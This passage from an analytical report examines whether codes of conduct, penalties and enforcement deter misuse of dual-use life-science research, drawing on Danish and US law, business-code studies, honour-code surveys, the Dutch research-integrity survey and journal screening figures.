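| Expulsion or refusal of membership | Professional society | A colleague complains, or a newspaper reports the work |
| Refusal of publication | Journal editors | Editors and referees read the manuscript |
| Dismissal | University, institute or company | A safety committee finds work it did not approve, or a colleague complains |
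| Loss of grants | Public or private funder | Reviewers read the proposal, or the funder audits the project |
| Loss of a licence | Government regulator | Inspectors visit, or inventories and sales records do not match |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors and courts | The police investigate, or a regulator refers the case |

Expulsion is probably the weakest of these penalties, because a society has few ways to find a breach unless somebody reports it, and a biologist can keep working without being a member.

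Editors have a much better chance of noticing a problem, because anyone who wants to publish has to show them the results. But they see the manuscript after the experiment is over, and the threat of rejection works only on people who want to publish, which excludes attackers.

Employers are in a stronger position, because they can dismiss staff who break safety law. British researchers may not know the details of that law, as the Royal Society pointed out, but they know the procedures. Every laboratory project with micro-organisms needs a risk assessment and approval from a local safety committee, and the more dangerous projects also need approval from national authorities. A researcher who skips these steps is doing unapproved work in front of colleagues who have followed them.

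An employer can also write its own dual-use code and make it compulsory. *Examples of Activities Across the Governance Landscape*, a US National Academies survey of measures in place in October 2018, includes the code of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute. The institute's staff must follow the code, which contains criteria for assessing the dual-use potential of a project and its results.

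#### Grants and the Commons committee of 2003

For most academic biologists, the penalty that matters is probably losing a grant. In November 2003 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended that the research councils, which distribute public money for science, use that funding to enforce an ethical code, and that learned societies make the code a condition of membership. Some people from industry and the funding councils doubted that a code would be useful. The committee replied that scientific bodies which called a code unworkable were "ducking their responsibility".

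The committee's main purpose, however, was educational. Genome Biology's *Antiterror ethics code urged* (2003) reported that the MPs wanted a code to raise awareness of how terrorists might misuse research, and the recommendation itself lists awareness and better education as the code's benefits. Education and deterrence are compatible, since a researcher who could lose her grant has a good reason to read the code. But the recommendations did not specify which acts would count as breaches or who would look for them, so a researcher could not estimate her chance of being caught and would have little reason to think it was high.

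The UK Government neither accepted nor rejected the idea. It called the code "an interesting proposal" and said it was already asking researchers whether one was "likely to deliver". In December 2003 the Foreign Office held a seminar with several of the bodies that would have had to enforce it, including the Medical Research Council, the Wellcome Trust and the Royal Society. The government planned more consultations for 2004, before the 2005 BWC meetings on codes.

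Funders did start to consider misuse more, but mostly when examining proposals. The Wellcome Trust and two British research councils consulted on the subject in 2004 and planned changes to how they award grants. A 2013 code from the DFG, Germany's main research funder, requires applicants to address dual use in their proposals and reviewers to assess it before the DFG approves any money. A funder that turns down a risky proposal keeps its own money from supporting the experiment, but it does not penalize anyone for breaching a code. Applicants might also learn to describe their work in less alarming terms.

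### Licences and prosecution

Denmark has gone much further than the Commons committee proposed. A national authority, the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, administers a 2008 law covering biological substances, equipment and technology usable in a biological attack. According to *Centre for Biosecurity & Biopreparedness*, a web page of SSI, the public health institute that houses the centre, licences are available only for professional and legitimate purposes. The bill put before Folketinget, the Danish parliament, set the penalty at a fine, or up to two years in prison in aggravating circumstances, and made companies liable as well as individuals.

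The centre describes the system in a handbook for other countries, *Efficient Practical Approach to Biosecurity* (2019). A laboratory that wants to work with controlled material has to assess its vulnerabilities, write a security plan and appoint a biosecurity officer, whom the centre trains. It reports purchases, transfers and destruction of the material, and submits an inventory at the end of each year. It must report thefts and losses immediately. Inspectors ask to see the laboratories, stores and paperwork, and question staff about current projects to establish whether the work is legitimate.

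These reports give the centre several independent chances of catching someone. For example, a laboratory might falsely declare that it has no controlled material, but any company that sold it some must by law report the sale. According to the National Academies, the centre also makes spot checks, screens publications, and can inspect unlicensed institutions if their research suggests dual-use potential. If Nagin is right about certainty, these reports and checks probably deter more than the two-year maximum sentence does.

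The handbook also contains an argument against heavy penalties. In the centre's experience, laboratories are open with an agency that is open with them, and they need to feel safe sharing their security problems. A laboratory that expects to lose its licence for admitting that a vial is missing has a reason to keep quiet. In the model's terms, raising C could lower p, and if p falls far enough, the heavier penalty deters less than the lighter one.

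American law also carries prison terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains that the United States created criminal sanctions to meet its obligations under the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and that the USA PATRIOT Act and other anti-terrorism laws expanded those sanctions. One provision, *18 USC 175b*, makes it a crime for a "restricted person" to ship, receive or possess certain listed pathogens and toxins. Someone who knowingly does so faces a fine or imprisonment.

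That offence depends on who has the pathogen, and a court can rule on it without judging the merits of any research. An authorised scientist who made a listed virus more transmissible would not commit it merely by running the experiment. Penalising her for a reckless choice of experiment would require another rule, such as a condition of her grant, and someone to decide what counts as reckless.

### If the law deters, is the code redundant?

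Critics of enforceable codes can accept the argument so far and still think the codes are useless. If a biologist locks her freezer to avoid prison, the criminal law has deterred her, and a code that repeats the law adds nothing. Rappert raised this problem himself, and added that people who want concrete reforms may see such a code as inadequate.

The usual reply is that the law needs a detailed standard to enforce, and a code can provide one. Denmark shows how much detail such a standard needs. Its law is short, and an executive order under it lists the controlled materials and sets the rules on licences, inventories and reporting. The centre still calls this order "just a guideline", because a diagnostic laboratory that holds a pathogen for a few days needs different rules from a research institute with a permanent collection. Turning the order into requirements for each facility is a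 very large part of the centre's work, perhaps most of it.

Details also need to change more often than laws do, and a minister can revise the order without going back to parliament. The official text, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om sikring af visse biologiske stoffer, fremføringsmidler og relateret materiale*, lists nine later changes, the latest from November 2025.

The deterrence model shows why detail in a code matters. Deterrence depends on how much more risk a researcher takes by breaking the rule than by following it. The invented example assumed that a biologist who went to the committee faced no risk of punishment. But suppose her funder can end her grant for failing to "consider the ethical implications" of her work, and nobody knows what that means. She might think she has a 6% chance of losing the grant even if she does her honest best, and a 10% chance if she doesn't bother.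 Skipping the review then adds four percentage points to her risk, an expected loss of four weeks, but saves her eight weeks. The penalty is as heavy as before but no longer deters her. It might also drive her out of a useful field, since she now risks punishment whatever she does.

In Denmark, however, officials wrote the detailed rules, though they consulted 48 organisations on the law. The Danish case therefore shows that a law needs a detailed standard, but not that the profession has to write it or that it should be called a code.

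Singapore provides a better example. Its guidelines on research with human subjects are not themselves a legal document, but the Ministry of Health requires doctors to comply with them, and the main public funder of biomedical research makes compliance a condition of funding. The guidelines give both bodies a standard they would otherwise have to write themselves, but would be purely advisory if neither body required compliance. They are meant to protect research subjects rather than prevent misuse, but a dual-use code could work the same way.

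The objection also depends on a law already covering the conduct. In 2014 the German Ethics Council recommended legally binding rules on dual-use research. The DFG and the national academy set up a joint committee as an alternative to legislation, and it supports ethics committees at research institutions. A funder's or employer's code is not redundant when no statute covers the same conduct.

Even when a law exists, scientists may not know about it. The Commons committee was concerned to find that a representative of a major research university had not heard of legislation governing what academics could do. In that situation, a code could educate researchers simply by mentioning the law, whose threat could then deter them.

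Laboratories sometimes improve their security even where no law requires it. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act of 2001 requires British laboratories to tell the police about certain pathogens, but it did not cover every agent that terrorists might use. Officials kept a second list of the agents it missed. According to the UK Government, sites holding those agents tightened their security voluntarily. They may have done so partly because they expected the Act to be extended to them. The government found the situation unsatisfactory and was considering such an extension.

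### Have institutions imposed these penalties?

There is very little public evidence that anyone has punished a life scientist for breaching a dual-use code. Rappert reported in 2004 that failure to punish breaches was a common criticism of professional and corporate codes in general. A Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, for practising medicine illegally rather than for breaching a code.

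In Denmark the centre can withdraw licences, and offenders can face fines or prison, but the centre says in its handbook that it hopes such sanctions "will rarely be necessary". During one real inspection, staff had left the key to a freezer of controlled substances where any thief could reach it. The centre gives this as an example of a danger that a facility can easily fix once somebody points it out. So even an inspector who can recommend punishment may spend much of a visit teaching.

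Penalties might be rare because the threat of them works so well that hardly anyone breaks the rules, because inspectors prefer to give advice, or because nobody is checking. The frequency of inspections helps to separate these explanations. Australia's regulator inspects every facility registered to hold security-sensitive biological agents every 18 to 24 months, and makes spot checks in between. If it found few serious breaches, that would be some evidence that laboratories were complying, though they might be complying because they had learned what to do. If a professional society has never investigated anyone, the fact that it has never expelled anyone is not evidence of compliance.

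## Whether codes change behaviour: studies in business, universities and software

Very few life scientists are known to have faced a penalty for breaching a dual-use code, so the life sciences offer almost no way to compare enforced codes with unenforced ones. Researchers can learn much more from companies, universities and software development, where ordinary misconduct is common enough to measure. The two views of codes differ on whether a code without penalties changes what people do.

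### Studies of business codes

The largest body of research is about companies. Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), gathered the empirical studies of whether a company's code works and sorted them by result:

| Relationship between codes and the desired outcome | Share of 79 studies |
|---|---|
| Significant and positive | 35% |
| Positive but weak | 16% |
| None that was significant | 33% |
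| Mixed | 14% |
| Negative | One study |

About half of these results favour codes at least weakly, but simply counting them would be a mistake, because they are sorted less precisely than the percentages suggest. A study of manufacturers by Mathews appears under three of the headings (weak, none and mixed), and the total reaches 79 only if each appearance counts separately. A study by Rich and colleagues is among the positive results, yet Kaptein and Schwartz write elsewhere in the article that its respondents, controllers and managerial accountants, saw no improvement in behaviour from adopting a code.

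A bigger problem is that the results depend on the research method. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their perceptions, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. In a 1980 survey by the Ethics Resource Center, for example, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Managers have reason to rate their company's code generously, and they may not know what their staff are hiding from them.

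Only four studies used more or less objective data. Mathews looked at 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. Codes had a slight but statistically insignificant effect on illegal behaviour. Kaptein and Schwartz doubt that this result is conclusive, because a company that fears legal action has an extra reason to adopt a code, and regulators may find a company with a code an easier target. Suppose that a code halves a company's violations, but only companies with twice the usual number adopt one. Companies with and without codes would then have the same number of violations, and a researcher would conclude that codes do nothing. The bias can also make codes look more effective than they are, since good management might lead a company both to write a code and to behave well.

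Following one organisation over time avoids some of this. When Schiphol airport in Amsterdam introduced a code, Kaptein and a colleague, Wempe, used an internal register to track damage to company vehicles. Six months later, damage had fallen by 25%. Unlike most of the studies, this one measured a change in what people did. But it covered only one airport, and managers who introduce a code may well change other things at the same time. Kaptein and Schwartz knew of only three studies that followed a code over time. They also warned that measurements taken soon after a code's introduction may overstate its effect, because the initial enthusiasm wears off.

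*The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a thesis from the Australian National University, reports that many of the primary studies are poor and that few researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses. We therefore cannot tell from the business research whether codes have an effect on average, let alone how large it is. The research is more useful for identifying what distinguishes the codes that seem to work.

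### An experiment with software developers

Experimenters can avoid the problem of companies deciding for themselves whether to adopt codes by choosing at random who sees one. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) did this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing.

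In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience were asked to imagine having just joined a company as a lead developer. About half were told that the backbone of the company's culture was strong ethical standards. The other half were told that it was the ACM code, and saw a brief version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. In one, the participant could download company data onto a personal hard drive to carry on working at home, or stay late at the office. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

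Participants who had seen the code of conduct did not differ significantly from those who had not on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions inspections. The response counts imply that about two in five professionals would have built the cheating software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of conduct, and 21 of the 56 who had not.

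This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reading a code is enough, but the experiment was small. On the dilemma about reporting a problem, 71% of the professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the same action. In groups of this size, chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have given significant results.

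The comparison was also demanding because the control group had been told that the company cared about ethics. The experiment therefore tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a one-line statement of the same kind. Both might have made people more careful than they would have been with neither. Participants also only stated what they would do, without the pressure from a manager or a deadline that developers can face at work.

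Kaptein and Schwartz had already objected to this sort of study in their review. They found that studies of students tended to be more negative than studies of managers and employees, and suggested that this was because many of the student studies tested people's decisions immediately after they read a code. Such tests assume a rather simplistic model of how codes work, since a code might have most of its influence over several years, as people hear colleagues cite it and see what happens to those who ignore it.

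The most interesting result in McNamara and colleagues' study concerned the Volkswagen scandal. Nineteen students mentioned it afterwards, and none of them had said they would build the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to build it. This fits NSABB's advice to teach codes with real cases. But the study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

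Earlier experiments on simulated decisions in other fields were more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also describe a 1996 study of information-systems employees by Harrington, which comes much closer to deliberate misuse because it covered acts such as breaking into computers, writing viruses and committing bank fraud. Harrington found that codes had little effect, while a person's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. Like McNamara's team, she measured judgements and intentions rather than actual crimes.

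### Do moral reminders reduce cheating?

Lichtenberg thought that most people misbehave a little when it is easy, and avoid describing to themselves what they are doing. In 2008 the psychologists Mazar, Amir and Ariely similarly proposed that many people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If so, reminding people of a moral standard just before they act should reduce cheating even without a threat of punishment, and a code could serve as the reminder.

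In their best-known experiment, 229 participants had a few minutes to solve as many grids as they could by finding numbers in each that added up to exactly 10. Beforehand, some wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, while others listed ten books they had read in high school. Half of the participants then tore out their worksheet and kept it, so nobody could check how many grids they had solved. The experimenters would pay two randomly chosen participants $10 for each grid.

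Participants who could not cheat solved about 3.1 grids, whichever list they had written. Among those who could cheat, people who had listed books claimed an average of 4.22, and people who had listed the Commandments claimed 2.77. The reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating.

In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a procedure the original authors had approved. Their main analysis covers 4,674 students at the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria. Students who could cheat claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 *more* grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. No laboratory found a clear reduction in cheating, and the effect was no stronger in laboratories with more religious participants.

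There may have been very little cheating for moral reminders to reduce, which makes it harder to conclude that they do nothing. Among students who had listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 in the original experiment, and the difference was not clearly above zero. Verschuere and colleagues found a larger gap, of 0.56 grids, when they compared claims with answers that the experimenters had verified, but some of that gap may have come from students who solved a grid and forgot to circle the numbers. The Commandments did not help on this measure either, since the gap was 0.83 grids among students who had recalled them.

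Recalling the Ten Commandments is also quite unlike signing a professional code. Ariely describes a closer version, in which students first signed a statement that the survey fell under "the MIT honor code". The 25 laboratories did not repeat that version, and Verschuere and colleagues suggested that future studies test honour pledges. So the replication removes a well-known reason for thinking that a reminder makes people honest, but a signed pledge could still work.

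### Honour codes and reporting by peers

Many American colleges with honour codes ask students to sign a pledge, and some expect them to report classmates who cheat. Bowers found in 1964 that students at colleges with honour codes reported less cheating. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño found the same in a 1993 study, reprinted as *Academic dishonesty* (2017), which surveyed 6,096 students at 31 American colleges and universities. A somewhat extended survey a few years later gave the same result.

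This is a much larger difference in environment than reading a code for five minutes, and three surveys over 35 years found differences in the same direction. But the colleges chose to have honour codes and chose to take part. McCabe and Treviño began with 33 institutions that had attended a conference on honour systems at Princeton in 1988, and 14 colleges with codes agreed to take part. A college that sends people to such a conference presumably takes its own honour system quite seriously, so these 14 may have been better than average. Students had also chosen these colleges, some perhaps because of the code.

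Self-reporting is a problem here too, because students who have signed a pledge may be more embarrassed to admit breaking it, even in an anonymous survey, which would make the code look more effective than it is. Estimates of the share of students who cheat, all from self-reports, range from 4% to 100%, according to *Experimental Design to Examine the Effectiveness of Honor Codes*. With a range that wide, a difference between two groups of colleges may partly reflect how willing their students are to admit cheating.

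Even if the difference is real, it does not show that a code works without enforcement. Peer reporting raises a student's chance of being punished, so an honour code that includes it is an enforced code in which students do much of the detecting. Peer reporting might be useful in laboratories, since a colleague at the next bench sees far more than an inspector who comes every two years.

Studying under an honour code may also affect people's attitudes later. *Faculty and academic integrity* (2003) compared the views of teaching staff, including some who had studied under a code but now worked at colleges without one. This group was more likely than their colleagues to think that students should be responsible for monitoring each other, and to say that they dealt with cheating personally. In a laboratory, handling problems personally could have drawbacks as well as benefits, because a scientist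 who speaks privately to a reckless colleague may never tell the biosafety committee.

### What Dutch scientists admitted

These studies covered employees, developers and students. The 2020 Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity is more relevant because its respondents were academic researchers. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Researchers at all 22 Dutch universities and university medical centres were invited, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. It asked whether they had fabricated or falsified data in the previous three years, and also about 11 lesser "questionable research practices", such as citing selectively or leaving a study's flaws out of the paper.

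The researchers used randomised response for the two most serious questions. In a typical version, each respondent privately rolls a die and must answer "yes" if certain numbers come up, whatever the truth is, so a "yes" doesn't prove that anyone is guilty. The researchers know how often the die forces a "yes", so they can still estimate what share of the group is guilty. They estimated that about 8.3% had fabricated or falsified something at least once. Of the respondents, 51.3% said they frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice.

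The survey by Gopalakrishna and colleagues cannot show whether the Dutch code of conduct for research works. Every Dutch university has adopted the code, as *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* notes, so there was no group without it for comparison. Gopalakrishna's team instead related misbehaviour to how strongly researchers support the norms of science and how likely they think they are to be caught, both of which a code is supposed to change. The team also asked about pressure to publish.

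The table gives odds ratios for a researcher who scores one standard deviation higher on each factor. A figure below 1 means these researchers were less likely to report the behaviour.

| Factor | Fabrication or falsification | Frequent questionable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Own support for scientific norms | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Belief that peers follow the norms | 1.20 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| Perceived chance of detection by reviewers | 0.62 | 0.99 (not significant) |
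| Perceived chance of detection by collaborators | 0.96 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Pressure to publish | 1.09 (not significant) | 1.22 |

For a researcher at the average 8.3% risk of fabricating or falsifying, an odds ratio of 0.62 corresponds to a risk of roughly 5%, and one of 0.79 to a risk of nearly 7%. The findings give some support to both views. Researchers who expect misconduct to be detected are less likely to commit serious misconduct, as the deterrence model predicts, and those who support norms tend to commit less misbehaviour, whether serious or minor.

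However, the detection result is odd. The questions asked how likely reviewers and collaborators were to notice *questionable practices*, so if fear of detection were holding people back, the effect should be clearest for those practices. Instead, it appears only for fabrication and falsification, which the questions did not mention. Misconduct may be shaping scientists' beliefs, rather than the reverse. A scientist whose invented data got past reviewers has learned that they miss things, and will rate the chance of detection as low. Similarly, someone who regularly cuts corners may come to think less of the norms. A survey that questions everyone only once cannot separate these possibilities.

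Researchers who thought their collaborators would catch problems admitted to just as much misconduct as those who didn't, which is disappointing for advocates of peer reporting. Collaborators are usually much better placed than reviewers to notice invented data, but perhaps people expect a collaborator to notice but not to report them.

It is also unclear how accurate the Dutch survey's admission rate is. The response rate was about 21% at the eight institutions where the researchers could calculate it, and people who had committed misconduct may have been less likely to reply. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey with 7,291 responses in which only 0.2–0.3% admitted fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Dutch scientists are probably not more than ten times as dishonest as Norwegian ones, so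 much of the difference must come from how the two teams asked and who replied.

What a survey counts also affects how one would judge a code. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries. They complain that the literature often confuses the use of questionable practices with their prevalence, and describe involvement in them as widespread but not systematic. If a code led everyone who uses such practices to do so half as often, it would have achieved a lot, but a survey that counted only how many people had ever used them would show no change.

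### From small dishonesty to grave harm

All of this research covers fairly common misbehaviour, because rare acts are nearly impossible to study statistically. Suppose, to invent some numbers, one scientist in 100,000 would deliberately misuse a pathogen at some point, and a code would halve that number. A researcher would need to follow several million scientists with the code and several million without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No such study is going to happen, so anyone who applies the existing results to biological weapons is extrapolating.

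The extrapolation is more reasonable for a biologist who skips a dual-use review because a rival is close behind her than for someone planning an attack. The biologist has a lot in common with the Dutch researchers who cut corners under pressure to publish, but the attacker has very little in common with a student who falsely claims to have solved an extra grid. Harrington's study of computer abuse is the closest to the attacker's case, and it does not support the idea that a code might stop him.

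These studies may also understate the value of codes, because they hardly test whether a code can educate. Students already know that cheating is wrong, and scientists know that they should not invent data, so the studies mostly test whether a code can make people do what they already know they should. A code that fails to make students more honest might still alert a virologist to a danger she had never considered.

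### Conditions that recur where codes seem to work

Kaptein and Schwartz ended their review by asking for studies that measure what surrounds a code as well as whether one exists. *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) examined a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into the organisation's work. Together with the existence of a code, these factors explained 32% of the unethical behaviour studied. The existence of a code explained very little by itself, and codes were counterproductive in some circumstances. Four conditions recur in this and the other research, though none has strong evidence behind it.

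**People know the code and have help in using it.** The single negative result in the 2008 review came from a 1994 study by the Ethics Resource Center. Employees had a worse opinion of how ethically people behaved at work if their company had only a code, but a better one if it also had ethics training and an ethics office. Employees may think an unsupported code is just for show, or a way for managers to shift the blame when somebody breaks the law. A university that adopts a dual-use code and never mentions it again could have the same problem.

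**Leaders support the code.** In a 1979 experiment by Hegarty and Sims, 165 business students decided whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated sales job. Those who received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention the subject. Managers can also undermine a code. Ford and colleagues described a boss who asks an employee to sign a report that falsely shows a break-even project as very profitable, and to destroy the real figures. They told some respondents that the company's code granted an amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth. This changed decisions by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not really effective, while Kaptein and Schwartz thought the experiment showed only that the boss had more influence than the code. On either reading, a code may not be much help to a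 junior researcher whose supervisor wants to publish a dangerous method.

The main evidence on whether codes work better when peers take part comes from the honour-code surveys, which cannot separate the effect of reporting by classmates from that of other differences between colleges. In the Dutch survey, researchers who thought their peers followed the norms were less likely to report frequent questionable practices, but no less likely to have fabricated or falsified data.

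The deterrence model predicts that a code will change behaviour only if detection and punishment are likely. An experiment by Laczniak and Inderrieden in 1987 seems to come closest to varying only a code's enforcement. Students worked through a pile of memos and letters as if they had taken over a manager's job, and the results suggested that a code made a difference only if it carried sanctions. This fits the model, but the students risked nothing real. Evidence from workplaces is less favourable. Farrell and colleagues surveyed 545 employees of eight companies in 2002 and found no connection between how consistently the employees behaved and whether the company had a code, distributed it or applied sanctions. With only eight companies to compare, they could have missed even a fairly large effect.

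## The record in the life sciences: awareness, journal screening and contested experiments

Evidence from the life sciences is about the right people, such as virologists with dangerous results, rather than business students working through invented memos. But it is patchy, consisting of some counts of codes, a large survey from 2007, figures from journals that screened manuscripts, and a few disputes over particular experiments. Hardly any of the people who collected it were trying to find out whether codes work.

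### How many societies had a code

NSABB's first working group selected 70 codes to study, using relevance to biosecurity as one criterion. Even so, only three addressed national security and two alluded to dual-use dilemmas. A random sample of professional codes would presumably have included fewer of either kind.

By NSABB's count, five societies had codes on dual-use research in 2006. Its staff searched again in 2010, looking at 50 associations, and counted 14. NSABB calls this a notable increase, but the 14 include some associations that had only a general statement on social responsibility or biosecurity and others that had only announced plans to write a code. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, for example, was counted because it had committed itself to "the socially responsible use of biotechnology". NSABB names three associations with specific codes, which represent American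 microbiologists, plant pathologists and doctors.

*Results of the Survey*, the National Academies' report on the 2007 survey, states that no scientific society had a code specifically addressing dual-use research. NSABB looked at much the same documents but counted the American Society for Microbiology's code, which covers misuse and biological weapons but doesn't mention dual use. The National Academies' stricter count is more useful here, because a microbiologist who reads that bioterrorism is abhorrent still doesn't know what to do about a worrying result in her own vaccine research.

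NSABB's staff compiled the 2010 list online, at first without contacting the associations. They could not tell how the associations used their codes, whether members who breached them faced sanctions, or whether members knew the codes existed. They also left out the codes of universities, where much dual-use research takes place.

### Members who did not know whether they had a code

The 2007 survey does show what members knew. The National Research Council (NRC), part of the National Academies, ran it with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general society. They invited 10,000 life scientists who were AAAS members, and 1,570 completed the questionnaire.

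According to the National Academies, 82% of those who answered the question thought that professional societies should have codes for dual-use research, and 9% thought they should not. Only 26% agreed that dual-use research needed more federal oversight, while 46% disagreed. Fewer than 40% wanted scientists to take an oath.

Supporters of codes were slightly more likely than other respondents to want funders to make applicants confirm that they had considered dual use, a requirement that about 60% of all respondents favoured. This counts against the cynical explanation that scientists like codes because codes keep regulators away. They seem to have objected more to the federal government in particular than to being checked.

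However, 66% of them did not know whether they belonged to a society whose code covered dual-use research, and 16% said they did. Of the people who named a society, 101 named the American Society for Microbiology and 85 named AAAS itself. AAAS decided against a code of conduct for its members in the late 1980s and still has none.

A code can hardly influence members who don't know whether it exists, so the 66% figure is probably the survey's strongest evidence against the view that codes were already working in 2007. It is not evidence that codes fail when people know about them.

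The respondents also had little faith in deterrence. When asked why there had been so few acts of bioterrorism, 87% rejected the idea that the threat of punishment deters terrorists, while 75% thought that terrorists prefer other means. These are only biologists' opinions about people they have probably never met, but they suggest that most of those who wanted a code wanted it for some purpose other than stopping terrorists.

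### Awareness in later studies

Rappert had by then been running his seminars with Dando for two years. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, wrote that research since then had found that relatively few practising scientists were aware of the destructive potential of their work. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, wrote that scientists had "largely ignored" dual use until a dispute a few years earlier over two papers on bird-flu experiments. If so, those papers had attracted more attention than a decade of codes.

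The Swiss Academy of Sciences tried to write a code after that dispute. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) reports that the academy invited life scientists to three discussion sessions and a panel, and that 46 took part. Those who worked with dangerous pathogens, and some in synthetic biology, said they already considered biosecurity when designing experiments. The others thought awareness in their fields was low, even among biosafety officers and the managers of institutes. Graduate students said nobody had mentioned misuse during their degrees, although their courses had covered research integrity and laboratory safety. The participants came from more than 30 institutes, only one of which was known to have its own guidelines.

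The findings are rough, since they come from 46 volunteers who were mostly estimating what other people knew, but they suggest where a code could teach the most. A virologist who works with dangerous strains of influenza probably gains little from learning that viruses can be dangerous, while a plant biologist or neuroscientist might gain a lot. The researchers in the 2001 mousepox experiment, for example, were trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents.

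The academy had planned to produce a code, but most participants doubted it would be useful. Many disliked the restrictive and negative tone of existing codes. Some wanted a statement of basic values instead, and others wanted more specific rules, which they conceded would be hard to write for all life scientists at once. Researchers whom Schuurbiers and colleagues interviewed in the Netherlands had similar trouble applying their country's general code. Many participants also questioned whether anyone could enforce a code. Almost all favoured education and open discussion, so the academy published a brochure with examples from real research projects.

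The Swiss scientists shared the aim of most advocates of codes but preferred a brochure. Self-interest may have influenced that preference, because a brochure would require even less of researchers than a code. One participant had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk of misuse, and only one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse.

### What scientists said they had changed

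Although awareness of codes was low, some scientists acted on concerns about misuse. In the 2007 survey, 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the question (15%) reported at least one change in how they conducted or managed research because they worried that somebody might use it for bioterrorism.

| Change | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 156 |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 |
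| Decided against a project or experiment | 69 |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 |
| Moved out of a research area | 49 |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 |

The result surprised most members of the committee that ran the survey. At a biosecurity forum in Budapest in 2008, 59 attendees, most of them life scientists, guessed how many American life scientists had taken such steps. According to the National Academies, 43 guessed fewer than ten.

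People who worry about misuse were probably more likely to fill in the questionnaire, so 15% is likely too high for American biologists as a whole. If nobody else among the 10,000 had changed anything, the true share in that group would be 2.6%, or 260 scientists, which is still far more than most of the Budapest audience expected.

Some of the changes may not have made anyone safer. Talking less about one's research is easy, but it can keep a colleague from pointing out a danger. Some respondents added hostile comments about foreign scientists, which the committee found disturbing. Some of the 72 who avoided certain collaborators may have acted on prejudice about nationality rather than evidence of risk.

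The survey had no question about whether codes prompted the changes. Codes may have played some part, since the microbiologists who could name their society's code were also likely to be doing risky work. The researchers could have checked whether people who knew of a code were more likely to have changed something, after allowing for the kind of research they did.

The survey offers a little evidence about penalties. In the United States, strict federal rules apply to listed pathogens and toxins called "select agents", while most other dual-use research had no comparable controls in 2007. If fear of penalties had been the main reason for the changes, people who had worked with select agents might have been the most likely to make them. But 24% of them had changed something, compared with 38% of those who considered their current research dual-use. The groups overlap, though, and the question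 asked about worries over misuse rather than the burden of regulation. Scientists who consider their work dual-use have, almost by definition, already started to worry about misuse.

Scientists may not recognise their own work as dual-use even when they see it on a list. The questionnaire set out NSABB's seven categories of experiment, and 82 respondents said that their research fell into at least one. About 30% of them nevertheless said that it was not dual-use. Some may have been right, because the categories are meant to select experiments for a first review, and some of those experiments will turn out to be harmless.

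Researchers reported much larger effects when asked about the select-agent rules themselves. The National Academies cite a 2006 study by Fischer in which all 28 scientists who responded had dropped at least one project involving a select agent because of the new regulations. There were also anecdotal reports of laboratories destroying their pathogen collections before they had to register them. The survey was small and may have attracted mainly people with a grievance. But if the reports are roughly right, binding rules changed what scientists did by driving some of them out of lawful research, a harm that a voluntary code is much less likely to cause.

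### Journals that screened for dangerous papers

Journal editors are best placed to penalise breaches of publishing norms, and some have kept figures on their screening. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) introduced special screening at its 11 journals, mainly for manuscripts on select agents. The Royal Society gives ASM's early figures, and Rappert collected figures from other organisations.

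| Who screened | Period | Submissions | Flagged for extra scrutiny | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology | 2002 | 13,929 | 313 | Two went to the full publications board |
| American Society for Microbiology | January to July 2003 | 8,557 | 262 | None went to the board |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 in biology | 28 | None rejected over dual use |
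| Wellcome Trust (grant proposals) | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | None judged a concern on balance |
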